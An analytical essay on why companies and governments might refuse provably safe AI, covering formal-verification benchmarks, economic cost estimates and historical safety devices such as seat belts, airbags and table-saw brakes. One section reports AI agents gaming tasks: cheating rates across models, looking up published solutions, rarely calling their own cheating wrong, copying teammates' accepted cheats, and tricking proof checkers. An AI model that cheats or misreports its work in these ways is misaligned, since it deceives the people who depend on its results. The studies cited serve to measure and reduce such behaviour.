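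In one respect, though, a proof should make a foreign system easier to accept, because the buyer can check that the system obeys the stated limits without taking the supplier's word. Ammann adds that rivals could verify some properties of each other's systems through zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government that fears hidden behaviour in foreign software should welcome such checks, but one that wants no limits at all gains nothing from them.

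### Objections that would remain

If somebody delivered a working system with a good proof, and the people it affected could help write its specification, the charge of vaporware would no longer apply. The complaint that proofs take too much labour would also largely disappear, and it is already getting weaker. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one specialist used ordinary AI subscriptions to verify a complete system, from the application down to the chip design, in five weeks, though the specialist does not claim that other people could do the same.

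The model would match the world more closely, but never perfectly. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats the stated assumptions of a proof as a strength, because other people can inspect them. Ammann likewise argues that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that in this one they are at least written down. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, concludes that verification cannot eliminate all risks but can secure many vulnerable components. The objection therefore gives a party reason to keep testing and monitoring a proven system, but little reason to prefer an unproven one.

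People would also still disagree about the rules. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) has a machine check the long proof and a person decide whether it answers the right question. People will decide this differently. Patients waiting for a gene therapy and officials worried about pandemics could both read and understand the same specification and want opposite changes. An open process gives both groups a hearing, but one will still have to live under a rule it voted against.

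Howard's objection would still hold if anyone kept an unrestricted copy. A government's objection to foreign control would mostly go away if it could write its own specification, check its own proofs and renew its own certificates. But the more freedom each government has over the specification, the less the proof protects everyone else, because a regime could prove that its AI never disobeys the regime.

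### Telling an objection from an excuse

The most informative evidence of whether doubt explains a party's refusal is what the party uses instead. A hospital that distrusts the dose-limited pump and has nurses give painkillers by hand is acting on its doubt. If it keeps using pumps with no limit, it needs some further reason, such as cost, because those pumps leave open every risk the proof misses as well as the ones it covers. The same goes for a developer that rejects a specification as incomplete and then releases a model with no specification.

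Sincere critics can also usually name what would change their minds. Hatfield-Dodds chose a test, agreed on an arbiter and risked $10,000, and he said he would love to see a demonstration even if it lost him the bet. A company that calls provably safe AI "not mature enough" can keep saying so indefinitely unless it states what would count as mature. If someone then meets that condition, observers can see whether the company adopts the design or raises a new objection.

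A gene-therapy company that dislikes the rule about cell entry could propose an exemption for the viruses it uses, which would suggest it wants a better rule. If it rejects every version, including one that permits all its current work, it probably objects to having any rule.

Arguments about power can be tested in a different way, by asking whether the party would give up the same power. *Provably Safe AI* mentioned Mark Zuckerberg's case for releasing powerful models openly so that defenders can use them. One commenter doubted that Zuckerberg meant it, partly because Meta's Llama models were not truly open source, and called the position "just tactically useful right now". A company that warns about concentrated power but keeps unrestricted models for its own staff deserves the same suspicion.

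These checks do not settle whether the objection is correct. The laboratory problem is hard even if a company raises it only to avoid regulation. A sincere executive may also be wrong, because motivated reasoning can lead people to believe a convenient objection. Naming a condition in advance helps here too, because it commits sincere and cynical executives equally.

If a government says it won't depend on foreign limits, others can test that objection by offering it the design with full control of the specification, on chips it makes itself. If it accepts, it was worried about dependence, but if it still refuses, it probably objects to any binding limit on its AI. Outsiders will rarely learn the result for military systems, because a government can adopt or refuse the design for them in secret.

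## How much a safe design costs the party that uses it

A party that trusts the proof and accepts the specification may still refuse a safe design because of what it would lose by using it, and the views above differ widely on how much that is. Tegmark thinks safe tools can supply almost everything people want from AI. Gwern expects agents to beat tools at nearly any task, and LawZero sees no trade-off, at least for predictions. Nobody can measure the full safety tax until somebody builds a provably safe general-purpose model, but researchers have quantified several parts of it.

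### An economy without autonomous AI

The largest figure comes from the research organisation RAND. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares two imaginary economies between 2025 and 2045. AI only assists people in Tool World, while in Agent World it can also replace them and copy itself.

Output in both worlds is K^0.35 × (A × L)^0.65, where K is capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology and L is labour. In Tool World, L includes only people. In Agent World it also includes AI agents, each equivalent to one to ten workers, so the workforce can grow as fast as the country can buy computers. Doubling the workforce while capital stays the same raises output by 57%. Agents also do research. Sytsma assumes that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and human researchers alone can't multiply fast enough to compensate.

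Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045, Agent World's economy was on average about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, which Sytsma elsewhere rounds to three. A few explosive runs raise that average sharply. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, Agent World's economy would be only about 1.7 times as large. Tool World finished ahead in 2% of the runs.

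The gap depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and on how much of its income the country spends on computers. Sytsma tried values up to a thousandfold apart for the first of these. AI raises growth in Tool World by only 0.2 percentage points a year, which may be too low. Tool World's AI helps researchers but never directly makes other workers more productive, so the estimate leaves out gains such as a nurse treating twice as many patients with AI help.

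Sytsma also assumes that the agents are safe. The comparison therefore measures the loss from never letting AI work without people, which is only one way of making it safe. A provably safe agent that did the same work would belong in Agent World, as would Tegmark's self-driving cars. For provably safe AI, the loss could range from nothing to the whole gap, depending on how much autonomous work somebody can prove safe.

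Safety might justify accepting even the whole gap. Sytsma calculates that Tool World would need other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its slower growth through 2045. The higher figure is for the planner who minds risk least, for whom Agent World is worth 23% more than Tool World. This planner's welfare rises with the square root of output, so the formulas imply that even this planner should reject the agents if they had more than about a 10% chance of destroying the whole economy at the start. The other planners in the comparison should reject them at any chance above zero. These thresholds count only output lost up to 2045, not deaths. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, however, Tool World would need benefits worth 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

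A proof might only delay the agents. Sytsma also estimates that letting them start replicating a year earlier is worth about 60% of a year's GDP in the median run. But the method moves all growth forward by a year, including growth that would happen without the agents. The same method gives about 20% for an economy growing at 2% without agents, so the agents' own contribution is probably closer to 40%.

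### What a proof costs now

In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported rapid progress in getting AI to write proofs about software. The AI's success rate at proving that existing programs met their specifications had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When it had to write the program as well, it succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a largely automatic prover. Rust is a popular language for systems software, and the researchers used it with an add-on prover called Verus. Lean is a proof language popular with mathematicians, and it requires more of the argument to be written out.

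The figures come from a study that Tegmark co-wrote. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, counted a task as solved if at least one of several models solved it. A company that uses a single model would do worse:

| Task | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Prove an existing Dafny program | 96% | 89% |
| Write and prove a program in Dafny | 82% | 68% |
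| Write and prove a program in Rust | 44% | 31% |
| Write and prove a program in Lean | 27% | 18% |

The earlier 68% was also for a single model, so the fair comparison is a rise from 68% to 89%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the same two figures and describes the test as narrow. The models received short Dafny programs with some of the hints for the prover missing, and had to restore enough hints for the checker to accept the program.

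Results have improved a lot since then. In June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues) reported a score of 92.7% on the Dafny test with one system that repeatedly repairs its own attempts. The improvement in Lean is larger. When researchers introduced *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks, the best model proved 4.9% of them in one try. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that some entries in the set contain errors and that an AI agent proved 159 of the 183 correct ones. By October, *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) had settled all 189, proving or disproving each statement. These systems had many more attempts and better tools than the first model, so the improvement is not all due to better models.

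Suppose a company needs proofs for 1,000 functions. At a success rate of 89%, people would have to finish 110 of them. The October system also settled 597 of 600 statements of the kind that a program must satisfy to be correct. At that rate, people would have to finish only 5 proofs, although these would probably be the hardest.

Real projects are less tidy than this. *SeVerus* (2026) reports that the best agents solved over 80% of 849 proof tasks from real Rust projects, but the tasks came from finished projects, where people had already worked out many of the intermediate results. *Vero* (2026) uses a stricter test that counts only complete solutions for whole collections of code, since an agent can inflate a partial score by proving the easy parts.

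The specification is often harder for AI to write than the program. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 problems from programming competitions. The best one, GPT-5.5, wrote a correct program 97.5% of the time, a correct specification 57% of the time and a correct proof 14% of the time. It got all three right on only 7% of problems. The proof score probably understates what AI can do, because the researchers built the benchmark's own proofs with an AI agent that could keep trying for 20 minutes, and humans helped if it failed.

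Errors in specifications are easy to miss. One of the competition problems asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for each if the number isn't there. The original specification would have accepted −9 and −8 as an answer. After experts had reviewed the specifications, Xie and colleagues tested them on deliberately wrong answers and found 60 that were incomplete. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful proofs and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had bad translations, so in nearly a quarter of the sample the AI had proved something different from what people intended.

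The main work is therefore shifting from writing proofs to checking that they prove the right thing. Developers still have to test their programs too, since Breen and colleagues found that the prover and ordinary tests measure different things. But a proof need not make a program slow. The verified programs in Xie and colleagues' collection all met the competition websites' limits on time and memory.

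One specialist verified a complete system in five weeks with ordinary AI subscriptions. That is the closest thing to a price here, since these success rates don't measure cost, but few companies employ anyone with that skill.

### Programs and the networks that write them

These proofs apply to ordinary programs, not to the neural networks that wrote them, which can still be untrustworthy. Bursuc and colleagues had to block ways for models to cheat, such as inserting a command that tells the checker to accept a claim without proof.

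In Tegmark's plan, people would run only the verified programs. Tegmark said that if Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket, people would ask him to write it as code and then verify the code, rather than put him at the controls. People can turn only a modest share of what they know into code. Tegmark conjectures that this share grows with intelligence, and that more advanced networks will therefore be able to turn more of their knowledge into code.

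How much this design costs its user depends on whether he is right. A company might want AI to pay its invoices. A verified program could add up the amounts and never pay the same invoice twice, but the company would probably still need a network to read a supplier's angry letter and decide whether the complaint is fair. If it could use only verified programs, it would have to pay someone to read the letters. That wage would be part of the safety tax, and even a 100% success rate on programming tasks would not reduce it.

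### Whether an honest predictor is less useful

LawZero's claim that accuracy and safety support each other depends on how it would train its predictor. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to match the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign from the same data. Its training score gets worse as its answers move further from those probabilities. Serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and each would worsen the score, so training the predictor to be more accurate leaves less room for deception.

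This is a good reason to think that honesty won't make the predictor less accurate, but it doesn't show that the predictor will be as accurate as its competitors. The results on accuracy assume ample data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the predictor will explain what people write by looking for facts, and that it can distinguish facts from claims in fields where confirmed facts are scarce. They present these assumptions as hypotheses to test. They don't compare their predictor with an ordinary model trained on the same budget.

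Even a very accurate predictor might have drawbacks for the party that uses it. For harder questions, it may generate several possible explanations, evaluate each one and average the results, which takes more computing. It also withholds an answer when the risk looks too high, and someone has to label its training data as facts or claims.

Withheld answers matter more when the predictor guards an agent. If the guardrail wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions and a task takes 40 actions, the agent will finish without a false alarm only 45% of the time. A user who asks one question at a time would hardly notice the same error rate.

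The ban on rewarding the predictor for the effects of its answers may be a smaller disadvantage than it sounds, because LawZero can record those effects and add them to the data for a later training run. The predictor could then learn from a robot's failed grips, but training could not favour the version whose advice produced the best grips. This partly answers Gwern's point about learning from experience, though a rival that learns directly from success may still improve faster.

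LawZero is still researching versions of its AI that can act, so customers can't yet tell from its claim of no trade-off what they would give up by using a safe agent.

### Whether capable models have to behave worse

Existing agents provide some evidence on a narrower question, which is how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures this as an average over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked last.

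GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models on sale, so a model doesn't have to cheat a lot to be capable. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than its predecessor, Opus 5, whose rate was 14.1%, though the uncertainty is large (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5).

But these figures don't measure how much money, time or model ability OpenAI and Anthropic gave up for better behaviour, because the models differ in many ways besides their safety training. A direct measurement would compare two versions of one model that differ only in that training, on tasks where cheating can't raise the score.

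That last condition matters because cheating can make a safety tax appear where there is none. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but some of those passes came from cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Without cheating, they solved only 26.1%. If safety training stopped the cheating and changed nothing else, the pass rate would fall by more than a third. A buyer might mistake this for a loss of skill, even though the model would be just as good at the real work.

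Kouremetis also tried the easiest remedy, telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under instructions meant to prevent it.

A buyer also can't rely on asking the model afterwards whether it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reported cheating rates in AISI's cybersecurity tests of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so newer models were not consistently better or worse. A company that wants honest work from such models also has to pay for monitoring.

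An agent that behaves well alone may also start cheating in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% cheated when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A low score on Gray Swan's test might therefore be a poor guide to how agents behave when a company runs hundreds of them together.

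Even the best score, a cheating rate of 0.8%, is far from a proof that a model won't cheat. At that rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a capable model can behave much better than its rivals, but guaranteeing that it won't cheat is a different problem, and the cost of solving it is still unknown.

### Who pays

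Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which a user asks an agent to free up space in shared storage, and the agent deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using. A more careful agent might free less space, which would leave its user worse off but benefit the organisation.

A safe system can be better for society even when an unsafe one is worth more to its owner. Suppose an unsafe system is worth 150 to its owner and does an average of 70 in damage to other people, while a safe one is worth 100 and harms nobody. The owner loses 50 by choosing the safe system, but society as a whole gains 20, so calling the 50 a safety tax is misleading for anyone but the owner.

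The cost to society can also be larger than the cost to the user. If one bank out of ten keeps a loan officer to check its AI's decisions, it has higher costs than its rivals and may lose customers to them. Borrowers lose little, because they can go to the other nine. If all ten banks have to keep an officer, none of them falls behind, but borrowers everywhere pay more. RAND's comparison is about a whole economy giving up autonomous AI, which is like all ten banks keeping an officer. A company deciding whether to adopt a safe design by itself is like the single bank, and the expense could ruin it even if the cost to the economy is tiny.

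## Safety devices that makers and buyers turned down

Professional hockey players in the 1960s were in much the same position as the single bank. A helmet protected the player who wore it, but many players thought it would put him at a disadvantage against bareheaded opponents, and few wore one. Carmakers, toolmakers, gun dealers and railway companies have also turned down safety devices that worked. They had many of the motives that AI companies might have, and we know how most of these disputes ended.

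### Hockey helmets

In 1969, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a severe head injury from an opponent's stick. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) with a *Newsweek* report on why players still went without helmets. Bobby Hull, a star in Chicago, blamed vanity. Others feared ridicule or thought a helmet would make them play worse. One player said that going without was foolish, but that he did it because everyone else did, and that nobody would mind if the league forced them all to wear one. Don Awrey, who had seen Green's injury, told the magazine he would start wearing a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that he didn't.

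Players almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret, according to a 2005 column in the Taipei Times. Schelling's explanation is that each player's best choice can differ from the group's. For example, a player who wears a helmet might gain 6 points in safety but lose 10 in performance. He would also gain up to 10 points, depending on how many of his opponents wear helmets.

| Share of other players in helmets | Payoff without a helmet | Payoff with a helmet |
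|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −4 |
| 40% | 4 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 |
| All | 10 | 6 |

A player is 4 points better off without a helmet whatever the others do, so nobody wears one and everybody gets 0. If they all wore helmets, each would get 6. Schelling calls this a prisoner's dilemma with many players, and asks how large a group must be before its members gain by cooperating even if nobody else joins. In this example, the group must be just over 40% of the league. If half the league wears helmets, each wearer gets 1 point and everyone else gets 5, so every wearer is tempted to go without.

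Whether a group benefits from cooperating can depend mostly on how many people join or on how many stay out. In Schelling's example, whalers who want a lighthouse can benefit if enough of them share the cost, however many others use the light for free. But if they agree to limit their catch, enough whalers hunting without restraint can make the limit worthless to those who obey it. AI developers who shared the cost of writing specifications would be like the whalers building a lighthouse. If they wanted to prevent a catastrophe that any one unsafe system could cause, they would be more like the whalers limiting their catch.

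A rule can also change how people judge someone for using a safety device. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look cowardly, but nobody thought a baseball batter was timid for wearing the helmet his league required.

In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for players who signed their first professional contracts from that June onward. Established players could sign a waiver and play without one, and the last to do so, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. Most players were already wearing helmets when the rule came in, which would not happen in the example above. The disadvantage of wearing one was probably smaller than players had believed, or it shrank as helmets became normal. Schelling also allows that some good habits sustain themselves once enough people have adopted them.

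### Ford's safety package

Ford advertised its 1956 cars on safety. Stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to absorb the force of a crash were standard, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Within a year, Ford had gone back to advertising style and horsepower. Many carmakers concluded that "Safety doesn't sell", according to *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, The Henry Ford museum's note on one of the advertisements.

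Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, argues that they drew the wrong lesson. Compared with other new options, the safety equipment sold well:

| Option on Ford cars | Buyers who ordered it in its first year |
|---|---|
| Safety padding (1956) | 45% |
| Automatic transmission (1951) | 25% |
| Seat belts (1956) | 11% to 14%, depending on the count |
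| Tinted glass (1952) | 6% |
| Power steering (1953) | 4% |

Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month. Its car sales fell 25.5% that year, but the industry's fell 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose from 27.6% to 28.4%. This is good evidence that safety advertising did not drive customers away, but weaker evidence that it attracted them, because Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own. At least six in seven buyers turned down the belts, which Ford believed could halve road deaths if every vehicle had them.

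Some of their reasons were mistaken. People thought a belt would trap them in a burning or sinking car, and that they would be safer if a crash threw them clear. Researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury, and that only 0.2% of cars caught fire after a crash that hurt someone. Other doubts were reasonable. When Consumers Union, a product-testing organisation, tried 39 brands of belt in 1956, two-thirds failed its minimum standards. Buyers couldn't tell a good belt from a bad one by looking, and a checkable safety certificate could remove that kind of doubt.

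General Motors (GM), the largest carmaker, opposed seat belts. Its safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, said, "We're just waiting to find out if they are any good." But GM had refused to help pay for the Cornell research that could have shown whether belts worked, while Ford and Chrysler covered half the research budget. An industry association under GM's influence also opposed work on a common standard for belts. If GM's doubts were sincere, it would have had good reason to support both the research and the standard.

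Ronan repeats the consumer advocate Ralph Nader's claim that GM executives pressed Ford to drop its safety campaign because talk of crashes spoiled the romance of driving. If so, Ford's rivals had a reason to resist the campaign even if they lost no customers to Ford, because it reminded people that all cars were dangerous.

The US government required seat belts in new cars from the late 1960s, but most people didn't wear them. Belt use rose substantially only after states began to require it in the 1980s. Adoption, in the sense used earlier, included both installing the belts and wearing them.

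### Airbags and the long road to a mandate

Airbags seemed likely to solve this problem because they work without the driver doing anything. GM offered them on some of its large cars from 1974 to 1976, for $225 to $315. It could have made 300,000 cars with airbags over those three years but sold only 10,243, fewer than one in 200 of the cars it offered them on.

Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983) used interviews with dealers and customers to explain the airbag's commercial failure, and concluded that sellers would first have to calm buyers' fears. Buyers and some dealers worried that an airbag might go off by accident or block the driver's view. Choosing the airbag also meant giving up a popular adjustable steering wheel. Yet in a 1976 GM survey, only 4% of airbag owners said they would refuse an airbag at no extra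 cost, compared with 30% of other owners. Nearly half of the airbag owners had one simply because the car they wanted came with it.

Low sales also made it hard to show that airbags worked. Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, counted about 11,000 GM cars with airbags, including a test fleet, and judged that they had not been driven far enough to support statistically valid conclusions about safety. A new safety device can sell poorly and remain unproven for years, because buyers want evidence that only widespread use can provide.

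The government's attempt to require automatic protection took even longer. Justice Byron White summarised its history in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). Regulators proposed a rule in 1969, then issued about 60 notices imposing, amending and withdrawing it. For a time they let carmakers install a device that kept the engine from starting until people fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it. In 1976, the transportation secretary found airbags practical and affordable but suspended the automatic protection requirement because he expected the public to resist. His successor brought it back a year later.

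The rule required automatic protection but let carmakers choose the device. Regulators expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981, carmakers were planning to put automatic seat belts in about 99% of them, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. Carmakers would have complied with the rule while giving little protection to the people who most needed it. The Reagan administration then withdrew the rule, arguing that it no longer promised much benefit for its cost of about $1 billion. The Supreme Court found this explanation inadequate, partly because the regulators had never considered requiring airbags.

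A new rule followed in 1984, and carmakers began phasing in automatic protection with the 1987 models. By then, according to a Justice Department brief, the government had spent nearly 15 years on analysis, rulemaking and litigation.

After that, demand for airbags grew faster than the rule required. Albaum (2005) reports in *Safety Sells* that carmakers sold about 500,000 cars with driver airbags in the 1989 model year and 2.3 million in 1990. In March 1990, two Chrysler cars with airbags crashed head-on in Virginia and both drivers walked away. Chrysler, whose chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had fought airbags for years, advertised this heavily on television. By the 1994 model year, 91% of car models had airbags, several years before they became compulsory in all new vehicles under a 1991 law.

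Albaum, a former executive at an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, argues that the airbag industry would have collapsed in the early 1980s without government help. GM's poor sales and the carmakers' plan to use automatic belts almost everywhere support his claim. But the public had also become more concerned about road safety by the late 1980s, so the rule may not be the only reason airbags spread.

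The opponents were right about some things. In 1984, regulators predicted that airbags alone would reduce front-seat deaths by 20% to 40%, but the later estimate for drivers was 14%. By January 2004, airbags had saved nearly 14,000 people but killed more than 130, including many children. Carmakers had long warned about the danger to children in the front seat. To reduce that danger, regulators allowed less forceful airbags, and safety campaigns urged parents to put children in the back.

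### The table saw that stops for a finger

In the late 1990s, the physicist and patent lawyer Stephen Gass invented a brake that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts much better than dry wood, so touching the blade changes the signal, which releases a spring that pushes an aluminium block into the teeth. The blade stops within about five thousandths of a second, usually leaving a nick instead of an amputation. The user then has to replace the brake and often the blade.

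Gass and his partners first hoped to license the brake to established toolmakers, who could have used it to reduce injuries and lawsuits, according to Peter Martin's forum post *Government REVERSES SawStop Decision*. After years of rejection, they started selling their own saws under the name SawStop.

The toolmakers objected to the royalties and the cost of redesigning their saws, and said that wet wood could set off the brake. Gass argued that they were also worried about liability. If a company put the brake on one model, anyone who lost a finger on another of its models could tell a jury that the company knew how to prevent the injury. But companies could also be sued for leaving the brake out. In 2010, a Boston jury awarded $1.5 million to a flooring installer who had hurt his hand on a Ryobi saw without the brake.

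AI developers could face the same problem. If a company sold one provably safe model, people harmed by its other models could sue and use the safe one as evidence that the company could have made the others safer. A company that expected many such lawsuits might prefer not to offer the safe model.

SawStop's founders also asked the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 2003 to set a performance standard that would prevent or reduce blade injuries (CPSC, 2023). The commission published a preliminary notice in 2011, a proposed rule in 2017 and a revised proposal in 2023, which the commissioners approved by three votes to one. The dissenter pointed out in a CPSC statement that the company asking for the rule held more than 100 related patents, and that the rule might create a monopoly.

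SawStop's conduct made this worry reasonable. The toolmaker Bosch had launched a rival saw that pulled the blade below the table without damaging it, but SawStop won a patent case that barred Bosch from importing the saw into the United States. In February 2024, SawStop offered to share one remaining key patent if the commission adopted the rule, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. By then, other patents had expired, and companies such as Altendorf and Felder had found different ways to stop a blade, often using cameras and AI.

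The offer came too late. In August 2025, the CPSC announced that it would withdraw several rules, including some that had gone years without a final decision (CPSC, 2025). It formally withdrew the table-saw rule that September and said any future rule would need a new proposal. Its acting chairman later listed the withdrawal among the CPSC's achievements, saying it had prevented a monopoly.

A consumer group estimates that table-saw blades injure 54,850 Americans a year and cause 4,000 amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. That comes to about $73,000 per injury. The group was campaigning for the rule, but even a much lower figure would be a large cost that most saw makers don't pay. The brake worked and anyone could buy it, but opponents of a mandate could reasonably object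 that one company controlled the patents.

### The first personalised gun

A personalised or "smart" gun fires only for an authorised user. It could stop a child from firing a parent's pistol, or a thief from using a stolen one. In 2002, New Jersey passed a law intended to speed up adoption of these guns. Once a dealer anywhere in the United States offered a personalised handgun for sale, the state would start a three-year countdown, after which New Jersey dealers could sell ordinary customers only personalised handguns.

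This gave people who opposed the mandate a reason to stop the first sale, even in another state. In 2014, a Maryland dealer named Andy Raymond said he would sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that fired only when it was close to a matching wristwatch. He received death threats and quickly backed down. A California gun shop had already faced a similar backlash and denied that it planned to sell the pistol.

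New Jersey's attorney general later concluded that the Armatix did not meet the law's definition of a personalised handgun, because anybody could fire it if the watch was close enough. The sale that opponents fought would therefore not have started the countdown, but Raymond and his critics could not have known that in advance.

The law's sponsor, Loretta Weinberg, offered to repeal it if the National Rifle Association stopped obstructing the technology. In 2019, New Jersey replaced the ban with a requirement that gun shops stock at least one personalised model once a state commission approved one. In 2023, the American company Biofire began taking orders for a pistol that recognises its owner's fingerprint or face.

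The old law was probably not the only obstacle. The Armatix and its watch cost about $1,800, a lot for a small-calibre pistol, and in 2017 a hacker used cheap magnets to fire it without the watch. Many gun owners also feared that a personalised gun would fail when they needed it to defend themselves. But because of the law, even people who would never have bought the gun wanted to stop others from buying it.

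The 1984 airbag rule also depended on a future event, but it gave its opponents a much more useful incentive. The government would drop the rule if enough states passed strong seat-belt laws, so carmakers who wanted to avoid airbags lobbied for those laws, and many states passed them. Belt use rose, but most of the laws were too weak to meet the federal conditions, so the airbag rule stayed in force. A law that required provably safe AI as soon as one company offered it would repeat New Jersey's mistake, because every other developer would have a reason to stop that company.

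### Railway couplers and air brakes

American railway workers in the nineteenth century joined freight cars by hand. A brakeman stood between two cars as they rolled together, guided an iron link into place and dropped a pin through it. If he was slow, the cars crushed his hand or his body. In the year to June 1893, coupling accidents killed more than 400 railway workers and injured about 11,000, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. Other brakemen fell from the roofs of moving trains, where they worked the hand brakes.

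Inventors had solved both problems about 20 years earlier. Eli Janney patented a coupler in 1873 that locked when two cars met, and George Westinghouse had developed air brakes that the driver could apply along the whole train. But railway companies would have to pay for the equipment, while workers suffered most of the injuries. Courts often held that a worker had accepted the danger by taking the job.

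Even a company that wanted to protect its workers faced the problem of mismatched equipment. Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a car with a new coupler often had to connect to one without. A mixed pair still needed the link and pin and could be even more awkward to join than two old cars. A car without air brakes cut off the air to every car behind it. If cars join at random, the benefits come late:

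| Cars with the new equipment | Automatic couplings | Mixed couplings | Cars with working air brakes in a train of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 18% | 0.1 |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 9 |
| 99% | 98% | 2% | 26 |

Railway yards could improve on the last column by putting the cars with air brakes at the front, but sorting the cars took time. A company that converted its cars early would pay the full cost and get little in return until most other companies had converted theirs. A company with a provably safe AI agent might be in a similar position if the agent had to work with other companies' unproven agents, since the proof would not cover what those agents did.

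In 1887 the railways' own engineers, through the Master Car Builders' Association, chose Janney's coupler design as the standard. Companies could then buy couplers from competing makers and expect them to fit together. Many still waited, and campaigners led by Lorenzo Coffin, a former Iowa railway commissioner, pressed Congress to act. President Benjamin Harrison compared the danger to railway workers with that faced by soldiers in wartime.

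The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 gave railways until 1898 to fit automatic couplers and to put air brakes on enough cars for the driver to control each train. Regulators extended the deadline to August 1900. A railway that complied could refuse other companies' cars if they lacked the equipment, so latecomers risked losing business. A worker hurt by an illegal car could also sue, and the court could not hold that he had accepted the risk. By 1902, coupling deaths had fallen by more than half, although the railways employed many more people than in 1893.

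### Devices that nobody fought over

These cases make refusal look more common than it probably is. Historians, courts and journalists write about disputes, and few people write about a safety device that every company installed without complaint.

Suppose companies adopt 900 of every 1,000 safety devices quietly and fight the other 100. If historians cover half the fights but only one in 100 of the quiet adoptions, they will write 50 histories of fights and 9 of quiet adoptions. A reader would conclude that companies resist about 85% of safety devices, when the true figure is 10%. The sample can also understate resistance, because people forget devices that companies rejected so completely that nobody campaigned for them.

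Albaum reports that side airbags spread rapidly without any federal requirement, largely because front airbags had already proved effective and popular with buyers. When regulators worried that side airbags might hurt children, they asked the industry to write its own test procedures, and it did so in less than two years. European carmakers also adopted front airbags without a legal requirement, after drivers there read about the American experience. But both cases depended partly on the fight over front airbags in the United States, which had already persuaded buyers that the technology worked.

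The railways that resisted air brakes on freight cars had fitted them to most passenger trains years before the law of 1893. They usually kept their own passenger cars together, so mismatched equipment was less of a problem, and a passenger train crash could kill customers and ruin a company's reputation. Whether a railway accepted air brakes therefore depended on who would be hurt without them and whether the rest of the train had them.

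### What overcame refusal

Mandates often helped, but their design mattered. The railway law set one deadline for every company after the industry had agreed on a standard. The airbag rule gave carmakers a choice of devices, which weakened the rule at first but later let carmakers compete to offer the device buyers preferred. The table-saw proposal would have favoured one patent holder, and under New Jersey's first smart-gun law, a single sale of a smart gun could lead to a ban on selling other handguns.

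| Device | Main reasons for refusal | What overcame it |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey helmets | Fear of a disadvantage, ridicule, vanity | Gradual adoption, then a rule for new players |
| Seat belts | False beliefs, discomfort, unreliable products, GM's opposition | Federal rules on installing them and state laws on wearing them |
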